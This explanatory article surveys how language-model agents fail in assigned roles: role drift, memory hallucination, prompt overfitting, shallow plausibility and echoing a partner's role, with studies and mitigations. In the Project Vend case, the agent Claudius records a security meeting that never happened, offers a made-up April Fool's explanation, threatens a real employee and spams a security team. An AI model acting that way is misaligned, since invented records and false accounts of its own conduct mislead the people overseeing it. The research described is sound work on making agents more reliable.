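# Failures of language-model agents in assigned roles: role drift, unreliable memory, prompt overfitting and shallow plausibility

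## How a language model is given a role, a memory and a task

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model reads its situation, acts by sending a message or using a tool, and reads the result. Companies and researchers assign these agents roles that people usually fill, such as shopkeeper, negotiator, companion, programmer or simulated citizen. The agents fail in ways that a person in the same role rarely would. They gradually depart from the role (role drift), recall things that never happened (memory hallucination), depend on the exact wording of their instructions (prompt overfitting), and speak convincingly without consistent beliefs (shallow plausibility).

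Most of these failures appeared within two days at a small shop in San Francisco. In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the safety-testing firm Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet, for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes this first phase. A second phase with better tools followed. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not go bankrupt. They also described it as "a digital agent" that could hire people from Andon Labs by the hour for physical work.

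On 31 March Claudius hallucinated a memory of discussing restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out the error, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it wrote that it had gone in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. This was a second memory hallucination and also the beginning of role drift, since a digital agent has no body and cannot attend a signing in person. The drift was clear by morning, when Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

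Claudius then used the date to explain the episode as an April Fool's joke. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, which never took place, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human. This was another memory hallucination, now in the agent's written records. It was also shallow plausibility, because the story made sense of the whole episode but none of it had happened. Claudius gave this explanation to puzzled employees and went back to running the shop normally. None of these steps shows prompt overfitting, because detecting that would take a second run of the same shop with a reworded prompt, and Anthropic describes only one run.

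Anthropic did not predict from this one example that future agents would have identity crises, but it took the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models can be over long stretches of work. It did not know what had triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. Misleading parts of the set-up may have contributed. Claudius had discovered, for instance, that it was talking to people over Slack, not over email as described in its instructions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is several generations behind the models that Anthropic sells now.

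### Role and past as text

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. By default, developers who build on Claude must send the entire conversation again with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Developers can write the earlier replies in that history themselves, and Claude's next reply will continue from them in the same way. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its servers for a few minutes between requests, but the conversation is still stored outside the model.

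A model's *context window* is the text it can read at one time, and it has no other information about the current session. When Claudius answered a customer, any information it used, such as its name, its prices or last week's orders, came from either that text or its training.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with a children's game on 17 models of 2024 and 2025. The model reads an instruction to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then a stock reply in which it reports having done so, and then a single question, such as whether the number is 3. The researchers put each of the ten possible questions 200 times, always in a separate conversation. A player who really holds a number answers yes to exactly one of the ten questions, whichever number it is, so the chances of a yes must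 add up to one:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Seven of the 17 models never answered yes, for a total of zero. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which is close to right, but its total was 2.18 with numbers up to 3 and 0.08 with numbers up to 20. When models did answer yes, it was most often to the number 7. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models hold no number and instead produce a likely answer to each question, which is usually no.

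Models do better at keeping track of a secret when they can write it down and read it back. In another test, the model picks four secret numbers and follows a card-trick routine of shuffles and removals, after which two numbers should match. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 4 of 150 trials when it had to answer directly and in 48 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150.

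The other source of an agent's behaviour is the habits it learned in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue, and so learns to write in the voice of many different characters. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. This gives the model a default *persona*, the character it presents, and any assigned role has to work on top of it. Claudius lost money by handing out discount codes to customers who asked and giving away a tungsten cube, and Anthropic suspected that the cause was the model's long training in being helpful.

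Marks and colleagues also offer an explanation for the blazer. The Assistant draws on personas from pre-training, many of them human, and sometimes picks up their human details. They cite a similar case, in which OpenAI's o3 said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. The explanation fits both cases but doesn't explain why Claudius presented itself as human on one particular night of the month.

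### The agent loop

Ordinary software connects the model to the world. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and an agent that keeps a shop can work on the same plan:

1. The software starts with the *system prompt*, the text before the conversation that tells the model its role and rules.
2. It adds the history, meaning the messages so far together with earlier actions and their results.
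3. It adds any notes fetched from storage, for example yesterday's cash balance.
4. It sends all of this to the model in one call.
5. The model returns either a message for a person or a request for an action, such as a new price for a can of cola. The software carries out the action.
6. The software appends the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model returns a message and asks for no further action.

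In OpenAI's version, every item also carries a label that sets how much weight the model should give it. System text ranks highest and the model's own earlier messages lowest. An assigned role is therefore some high-ranking lines at the top of a growing text. Codex normally leaves the old text unchanged and adds to the end, so that the server can reuse computation from the previous call. This reuse gives the model no information beyond the text.

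Bolin notes that an agent may take hundreds of actions before it replies, so the growing text can fill the context window. Models also become less accurate at recalling what is in the window long before it is full, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. Developers have two main ways of coping with these problems.

*Compaction* replaces a long session history with a summary so that work can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, drops repetitive tool output, and then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. The summary may leave out a small detail that seemed unimportant at the time but matters later. Early versions of Codex also used a readable summary. According to Bolin, the current version gets back a shorter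 list of items, one of them encrypted, so a person cannot simply read the list to find out what the agent still has from the earlier session.

A *memory store* is a record outside the model from which notes are fetched into the context window. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey, says that such stores arose because the models are stateless. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into writing, managing and reading memories. Its running example is an agent that plans a trip to Beijing for a woman named Alice and a week later picks a film for her. To choose well, the agent must remember from earlier interactions that she is free after nine and never watches horror at night.

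The store can be as simple as a folder of files, as in Anthropic's *Memory tool*. The model issues commands to view, create or edit files, and the developer's application carries them out. The tool automatically adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that the context window might be reset at any moment. Claudius also had a note-taking tool, because a month of shopkeeping would not fit in its context window. Those notes recorded the meeting with security that never happened. Any later call that fetched them would have received the meeting as plain text, in the same form as the true entries.

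### The four failures defined

*Role drift* occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned role without anyone asking for the change. It can happen suddenly, as in the blazer example, or so slowly that no single reply looks wrong. For instance, a tutoring agent told to give only hints may be writing out whole solutions by the end of the lesson, even though nobody asked for them.

New behaviour counts as drift only if it no longer serves the role and nobody with authority over the role has changed it. When an employee suggested that Claudius take advance orders for unusual items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. This was not drift, because taking orders is part of running a shop. The discounts are a harder case because customers asked for each one, but nobody asked Claudius to abandon the task in its system prompt, which was to make a profit.

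*Memory hallucination* is a stored or recalled memory that is invented, wrong, outdated or missing. The error may arise when the agent writes, summarises, updates or reads back a note. For example, a personal assistant is using an outdated memory if it books a steakhouse for a user who gave up meat months ago and told it so.

An ordinary factual error concerns the world at large. If an agent says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a reader can find the mistake with an atlas, but only a record of the agent's own dealings can show that it never met Sarah. Claudius invented an account on the payment service Venmo and for a time told customers to send payments there. This counts as a memory hallucination because the correct account had to come from the shop's own records, not from general knowledge.

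*Prompt overfitting* occurs when an agent's behaviour fits the exact text or test cases of a prompt but fails to carry over to the role in general. A common sign is *prompt sensitivity*, a change in behaviour when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. A hotel agent whose prompt contains a worked example of a late check-out may handle late check-outs correctly but then offer one to a guest who wants to arrive early.

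Prompts written by experts have the same weakness. Claude Code's system prompt used to tell the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. The rule prevented many bad comments from older models, but it was wrong for users with other preferences and for code that needed a long explanation. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has since replaced the rule with an instruction to match the surrounding code. The company also cut more than 80 per cent of the system prompt for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding tests, so those models evidently did not need most of the rules for programming. The tests do not show whether an agent playing a shopkeeper or a companion could also do without most of its rules.

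*Shallow plausibility* is output in which each reply is convincing but the replies do not follow from stable beliefs, preferences or facts. A reader can usually detect it only by comparing replies with each other or with a record. An employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff a discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but offered them again within days.

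Huang and colleagues tested language models on a long version of twenty questions. The model was to pick one of 60 objects in secret and answer up to 250 questions about properties such as its size and weight. It failed when no object on the list fitted all its answers. GPT-4o avoided contradiction in 27 of 200 games and GPT-4o mini in none. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a fixed object. Their own check suggests that this is only part of the cause, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games when they named the object at every question and supplied the correct rankings. This 2024 model, at least, could be given the facts and still fail to use them consistently.

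Finding such contradictions by hand is slow. Anthropic recommends that developers use a plain computer check where one will do, calling it the fastest and most reliable kind of grading. *AI Evals*, a guide to testing AI products, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. A program can check the log to see whether the agent chose the right order and whether it waited for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer. No such check can decide whether an agent still behaves like a shopkeeper, so for questions of that kind researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that scores the output of another. The judge is also limited to what is in its context window. If it reads Claudius's account of the security meeting without the shop's records, it cannot find out that the meeting never happened.

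## How an assigned role fades as a conversation grows

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured role drift without a model judge by using instructions simple enough for a program to check, such as one to reply in French. They put together 100 system prompts in five categories: how to answer multiple-choice questions, the agent's character, the format of its answers, facts it must remember, and the language it speaks. Each prompt has a *probe*, a fixed question that tests whether the agent still follows the prompt, and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1.

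For the prompt "Always reply in French", the probe is a question about what the agent does in London as a tourist, and the program returns the probability that the answer is in French. Another prompt is to respond with lots of joy. Its probe is a question about the agent's most disappointing experience, meant to tempt it out of the role, and the program scores the sentiment of the answer.

The test has four steps:

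1. Two copies of the same model receive different system prompts. One copy plays the user, and the other is the agent under test.
2. The user copy opens with a random starter, such as a question about celebrity culture. The two then talk for eight rounds, with one message from each side per round.
3. The researchers return to each round, replace the user's message with the probe, and have the agent answer from that point. The original conversation stays as it was, so the probe cannot influence later rounds.
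4. The program scores the answer.

Li and colleagues used LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, to run 200 conversations between agents with randomly paired prompts. On average, an agent followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. They plot this decline but give no figures for it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its adherence still fell by 10 per cent.

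Li and colleagues also tested the agent with the partner's probe. Over the eight rounds, the agent increasingly followed its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages. This is an early example of echoing, in which an agent takes on the role of the agent it is talking to. In another run, the partner had no system prompt, and from this they concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the agent to drift from its own.

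### Attention decay

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes the next token, many components called attention heads compute in parallel how much weight to give each earlier token. Each head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose some.

Suppose the system prompt is the first n tokens of a text that is now t tokens long, and α(t, i) is the weight on token i. The prompt's share of attention is then

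π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, n)

If a head gave every token the same weight, this share would be n/t. A prompt of 100 tokens would get 10 per cent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 8 per cent once the agent had written another 250. The share would fall smoothly as the text grew, no matter who was writing.

Li and colleagues found a different pattern when they tracked one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly flat while the agent wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between replies, after the user sent a new message. They call the overall fall *attention decay*. Simple dilution would not produce such sudden drops, so the user's messages must matter in some way beyond their length. Training on human feedback raised the prompt's share in this model but did not stop the decay.

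Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, or an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A system prompt is short, so its arrows plausibly lie within a narrow cone. Attention adds up earlier arrows with positive weights, and a sum of arrows from one cone stays in that cone. The agent's own words therefore point in roughly the same directions as the prompt, and the prompt's share holds steady. The user's words don't come from this sum, so they can point elsewhere. A new topic or language widens the cone, and the prompt's directions become a small part of it.

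Li and colleagues prove the first half of this for a simplified model that lacks some standard parts, and they assume that its internal operations keep arrows inside the cone. For the second half, they show that enough random user tokens would spread the cone over the entire space. For the 70B model, which has 8,192 dimensions, their guarantee requires about 33,000 such tokens, eight times the length of a LLaMA2 context window, and people do not write random tokens. They also give a looser result for user text that adds only some new directions. The argument could explain the steps in the curve, but it does not establish that real models work this way.

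Li and colleagues observed attention decay and role drift together, but only hypothesized that the decay causes the drift. They also measured the two in different models, drift in the 70B model and attention in a single head of the 7B one.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly on small models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts. After t tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to t^−α, where α is now a rate of forgetting, between about 0.55 and 0.7 in the later layers of trained models. At a rate of 0.6, making the passage ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter. Xiang then added a correction that cancelled the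 dilution of attention to the prompt, which stopped the decay in networks early in training.

The result supports the hypothesis, at least for small models. It also shows that π(t) is an imperfect measure. Trained models put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and this attention carries almost no information specific to the prompt. A prompt can therefore receive a large share of attention and still have little influence. Xiang's smooth decline is consistent with the flat stretches that Li and colleagues saw, because all of Xiang's passages came from outside the model and, on the geometric account, outside text weakens the prompt.

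In ordinary use, the model writes part of the conversation itself, and Xiang expects the prompt to influence later replies mainly through that text. Ten earlier replies in French can keep an agent writing in French even if the instruction at the top now has little effect. If so, a role should last longer in conversations where it keeps coming up.

### Turning up the attention

If a prompt fades because it receives too little attention, one remedy is to give it more. Li and colleagues proposed *split-softmax*, which rescales the weights in every attention head each time the model writes a token. It needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model do not have. With π as the prompt's current share and k as a setting between 0 and 1, the new weights are

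- for tokens in the system prompt: α′ = α × π^k / π
- for all other tokens: α′ = α × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

If a prompt has a share of 0.10 and k is 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32, so each prompt token counts about 3.2 times as much as before. The share of the rest of the text falls from 0.90 to 0.68, so every other weight is multiplied by about 0.76. The total is still 1, and tokens within the prompt keep their relative weights. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values have a stronger effect. The boost also grows as the prompt fades. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.02 rises about sevenfold, to 0.14.

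The other text loses weight, so the model may become worse at using it. Li and colleagues measured this effect by asking the agent questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, in the middle of a conversation. They compared split-softmax with two existing methods whose strength can also be adjusted.

The simpler of the two is to repeat the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages, where the user does not see it. The other, *classifier-free guidance*, runs the model once with the system prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

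log p(new) = log p(without) + g × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

Here p is the probability of a possible next token, and g sets the strength of the prompt's effect. If the prompt doubles a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, then g = 2 doubles it again to 0.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Strengthening any of the three methods lowered the exam score. For the same drop in score, split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its prompt as the other two. When Li and colleagues set each method to lower the score by about 0.5, guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in longer conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition early on, but repetition did better in later rounds, though it used much of the context window. To save computation, they ran this comparison on only five system prompts, in 20 ordered pairs. The comparison gives no clear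 reason to prefer split-softmax to plain repetition for a long-running agent.

Xiang found a similar trade-off in 2026. A mild boost to the prompt made a model follow its instruction more closely, but the model also predicted text slightly less well and repeated the instruction itself. In conversations of several turns, a boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant one of the same average size. *SinkTrack* (2026) instead uses the first token, which receives high attention throughout, as an anchor for information from the context.

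### Newer models and longer conversations

Li and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their agents always talked to another model. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) replaced that second model with a fixed series of more than 100 user messages. They tested seven models from 2025 (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models) as eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its life or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

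A model judge rated how well each reply matched the character's knowledge and style and whether it stayed in character. In conversations about ordinary tasks, the ratings were significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. This fits the idea that a role lasts as long as the text keeps reinforcing it. Work agents mostly have conversations about ordinary tasks, and drift can also start early in coding sessions.

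The longest conversation with Gemini used 87,000 tokens of a one-million-token context window, so the description of the character was still in the window. The role therefore did not fade because the model ran out of space. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

As the conversations went on, the replies grew more like those of the same model without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues counted the word patterns that distinguished the two sets of replies and found 41 per cent fewer by the end. The change was sometimes for the better. At the start, Google's Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully. After 102 rounds it refused, as it would have without a role.

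Some roles hardly fade. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B play a patient in therapy, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a person chatting about their life. A larger model judged whether each line fitted the character's background. Between conversations of 10 lines and conversations of 60, the share of fitting lines fell from 0.74 to 0.57 for the patient, stayed close to 0.83 for the student, and rose from 0.49 to 0.71 for the chat partner.

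Simulated patients with depression tend to recover after a few turns of counselling. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which pushes models towards a helpful and overly cheerful manner. Using larger models did not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B scored about 0.95 or higher as students but only 0.64 and 0.46, respectively, as patients. Long conversations therefore seem to do the most harm to roles that differ sharply from a model's usual behaviour.

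Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. In their main test, models played customers of a shop or an airline who had a goal to pursue. At every turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and history. Their measure of the gap, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then fitted a line to its changes:

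D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and the gap settles at D* = −a/b, where the change is zero. The estimated D* for Llama 3.1 8B was 20.4. The other two models also fluctuated around a stable level.

This is good evidence against drift that grows without limit, but the conversations were short, and part of the gap is a difference between the two models that existed before either drifted. Drift would also level off if the agent had lost its role and returned completely to its default behaviour, because it could not drift any further.

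In the most recent test, newer models still drifted from their assigned role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day over 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four model judges rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3 on a clinical questionnaire, for a maximum score of 54. Without any correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. The main results combine the four models, so they do not show which one kept the role best.

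Earlier work by the same group found that models can also keep giving answers that fit the persona when asked directly, while showing less and less of it unprompted. Testing an agent only by asking who it is may therefore miss the drift.

### When to remind an agent, and of what

Most developers can change only the text a model reads. Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, which lowered the estimated stable level of drift for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. A model judge also rated all three models' replies 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale. The drift sometimes resumed after the reminder.

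Leins and colleagues compared reminders in 1,200 conversations, 200 for each of six conditions. One reminder told the agent in two fixed sentences to remember its persona, and another repeated the full persona prompt. Each came either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the symptom score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value.

In the sixth condition, a separate model read the persona, the last four messages and the ratings for each symptom, and wrote two to four sentences about what the agent should do differently. If the student had stopped seeming restless, for instance, the model could tell the agent to show restlessness in a way that suited the current topic. Each correction stayed in the agent's context for only one reply.

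| Correction | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt | Scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

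The last column starts at turn 8 because no correction could take effect earlier. Over the whole conversation, agents with specific instructions lost 7.7 points, about 61 per cent less than the 19.9 points lost by agents without any correction.

Sending reminders only after detecting drift had no overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. This kind of trigger responds only once the model has drifted from its role. It also used more reminders, typically five short ones or four full prompts per conversation, compared with three in the scheduled conditions.

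Repeating the full prompt worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the effect wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 between two measurements when the full prompt was repeated in between, and fell by 5.2 when it was not. This contrast is partly due to timing, because the second figure includes the steep early decline. The content of the correction mattered more than its frequency. In a separate set of runs, the final score with five scheduled repetitions was 13.6, hardly better than the 13.2 with three.

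The 87 per cent figure calls for some caution. The model that wrote the instructions saw the same 18 items that the judges used for the final score, so the agent may have learned to display the listed symptoms without becoming a more faithful student. The agent also received information about the recent conversation that the other conditions lacked. No human rated the conversations, and the four models that played the student were also the judges. Developers could start by repeating the full role at intervals, which takes little effort, and test specific corrections where they have a good way to measure how well the agent keeps to its role.

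### Training a model to stay in its role

Instead of using reminders, which leave the model unchanged, Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its role. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The model took part in whole conversations and received a score after each of its lines, with everything said so far as its input, whereas such training often scores single answers.

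Abdulhai and colleagues considered three measures for the reward: the share of lines that fit the persona prompt, the share that contradict nothing the agent said earlier, and a measure based on quizzing the agent about its background during the conversation. In longer conversations, agreement between lines increased for two of the models even as agreement with the prompt declined. The researchers suspect that lines written after the drift agree with one another. They chose agreement with the prompt as the reward. On that measure, the judge matched human raters for 88 per cent of the patient's lines.

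The table compares the original model with versions trained in three ways. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate example conversations. KTO trains it on stored replies labeled good or bad. In PPO, the reinforcement learning method just described, the model keeps producing new conversations as it learns. Each score is the share of lines that fit the persona prompt.

| Role | Original model | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
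|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Imitation was enough for casual conversation, but only PPO helped with the patient, the hardest role. The trained patient's score still fell from 0.95 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.88 in conversations of 60, but the original model scored only 0.57 at that length. The training did little harm to general ability, lowering the score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, from 22.9 to 22.5 per cent.

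A high score does not guarantee a realistic patient. Another model rated the trained patient's conversations at 40 per cent for adaptivity and 35 per cent for informativeness. Abdulhai and colleagues do not report these ratings for the original model, so the training may not have caused the low ratings.

Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated patients include Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid that people will find out he is less composed than he pretends. The judge evaluated this line without the questions that led to it and marked it as inconsistent with his background. A therapist would probably count the admission as progress. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a person's identity as fixed and may penalise changes that make sense.

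## How an agent takes over its partner's role

When two agents talk, one that loses its role may take on its partner's instead of returning to its default behaviour. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured this echoing in simulated sales by looking for messages whose language, viewpoint or aims belonged to the partner's role. Simulated people are also often too agreeable, but that is a separate fault, because a customer who accepts a poor price is still acting as a customer.

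The researchers, from the software company Salesforce, had one agent buy and the other sell. Each agent's system prompt gave it an identity, instructions and a private scoring rule, and each had tools that its partner could not use. The agents could exchange only messages. In the hotel version, the customer agent wanted a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for one night at no more than $150. It lost one point for each extra dollar on the price and gained three for a late check-out. The hotel agent gained ten points for completing a booking, a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit and one point for each amenity it added.

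In one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the customer and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the hotel. The hotel agent offered a late check-out in Room 103 for another $20, bringing the price to $160, and asked whether to go ahead. The customer agent replied that it had saved the offer "for you", listed what the hotel agent would be getting, and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel agent booked the room without remarking on this. Customer agents had a tool for saving offers, so the reply may have been partly accurate, but it mistakenly addressed the hotel as if it were the guest. By the customer's own scoring rule, the late check-out was also a bad purchase, worth 3 points at a cost of 20.

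In the full study, Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 versions of the customer agent, which differed in model and reasoning setting, with three versions of the seller. They ran these 66 pairings in hotel booking, car sales and industrial supply purchases. They also added a medical consultation, in which nothing is for sale, and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

### How often agents echo

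The rate of echoing in sales ranged from 5 to 70 per cent across models. The table shows the rate for four customer models in each of the three kinds of sale.

| Customer model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |

Two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, echoed in 11.5 and 9.1 per cent of conversations, less often than many larger commercial models. In the medical consultations, most models never echoed. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps the patient agent stay in its role. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit this idea, because it echoed in 30 per cent of consultations. In one consultation, a patient agent interpreted its own blood sugar readings and told the doctor that "your diabetes" might not be under good control.

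Models that reason before they answer echoed in 32.8 per cent of conversations on average, only slightly less often than models without reasoning (37.7 per cent). More reasoning did not help, as the rates at low, medium and high effort were 32.7, 32.8 and 32.9 per cent. When Shekkizhar and colleagues read the available reasoning, they rarely found an agent checking whether its next message suited its role.

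The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing lasted about 9.6 turns. The researchers think this may be a sign that agents lose their role as the conversation gets longer. But the hotel also confirms the booking at the end of a sale, which could explain the timing. In a second hotel example, GPT-5 confirmed a reservation for "Mr. Smith", the name the customer agent had given. The customer agent, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent back almost the same confirmation and said that "we" looked forward to welcoming Mr. Smith. It may have copied the kind of message it had just received, regardless of the conversation's length. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around turns 3 and 4.

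Li, Hammoud and colleagues had already seen paired models swap roles in *CAMEL* (2023). They had one copy of GPT-3.5 play a user, such as a stock trader, and give instructions to a second copy playing an assistant, such as a Python programmer. Sometimes the programmer began to give the instructions and the trader followed them, which the researchers called role flipping. They added "Never flip roles!" to the prompts, gave each side a fixed message format, and ended any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction.

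Despite these measures, the problem still appeared in the 25,000 generated conversations. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) describe one in which an accountant was supposed to instruct an actor who fetched bank statements. By the ninth message, the accountant was using the actor's label, "Solution", and offering to enter the expenses itself, to which the actor replied, "Next request, please."

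Das and colleagues rarely found flips in the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 across the whole collection. Longer conversations have more messages in which a flip can occur, so this difference does not prove that the risk grows with each message. The rate of flips differed up to tenfold between occupations, for example between web developers and accountants, and conversation length did not explain the difference. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified flips by signs such as irrelevant apologies and unhelpful praise.

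### What a completed sale hides

In the Salesforce study, 93.2 per cent of conversations ended successfully, which in a sale meant only that the two agents made a deal. A developer who tracked completed deals would think the system nearly always worked. All the echoing rates come from these successful conversations.

When an agent echoes its partner, the resulting deal may be good or bad for the customer. Mr. Smith's agent had already secured a price of $140 before it echoed, so the echo cost him nothing. In a car sale, the dealer asked $35,500 for a Toyota and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer agent, speaking as if it were the dealer, offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer accepted, which saved the customer $1,000. In another case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to buy supplies but formally offered to sell the supplier 100,000 battery cells for $320,000.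 The rate of echoing counts all such cases alike and does not measure their financial effect.

GPT-4o produced the counts by judging each conversation against a description of both roles and a list of warning signs, such as a customer who speaks of "our hotel". Human reviewers, who did not see its verdicts, agreed with it on 91.1 per cent of a sample. They disagreed with it on about 13 per cent of the conversations it had flagged.

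Three other judges were stricter about what counts as staying in a role. On the same set of conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0 per cent, while GPT-4.1, the strictest judge, found it in 46.2 per cent. The differences between customer models are therefore more reliable than any single rate, especially large differences like the one between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

### Prompts, reminders and a role field

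Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three descriptions of each role. For the customer, the shortest did little more than label the agent a customer agent. The next instructed it to act as someone who needs a room and wants the best value. The most explicit added that it represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue.

More explicit prompts brought modest improvements at best. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73 per cent of conversations, whichever prompt it was given, and OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the prompt is not the underlying cause.

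The prompts leave some doubt about whether a clear role description prevents echoing, because all three versions share some instructions that suit a hotel better than a guest. They tell the customer agent that it has "flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and that its score determines its commission. The term "customer agent" also sounds like a job in customer service. A fair test would need a prompt without these lines.

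The researchers also tried adding a reminder of the agent's identity to the end of the agent's latest message in the history every few turns. The agent then began to copy the reminder into new messages, where its partner could read it. One customer agent confirmed a reservation as if it were the hotel, asked whether it could help with anything else, and then repeated the reminder that it was a customer agent.

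A *structured response* worked much better. Instead of free text, the agent had to fill in two fields:

1. The "role" field holds a short description of the agent's identity.
2. The "message" field holds its complete reply.

The software passed only the message to the partner. With this format, agents echoed in 9 per cent of conversations.

The role field may help partly because the agent fills it in before writing the message. A message that follows "customer booking a room" is more likely to be one that a customer would write. The reminder that failed came after the message, too late to affect it. The field also repeats the role at every turn, which keeps it in recent text while the system prompt gets further away. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test these reasons separately. The agent could still enter its partner's role in the field, much as the accountant used the actor's label.

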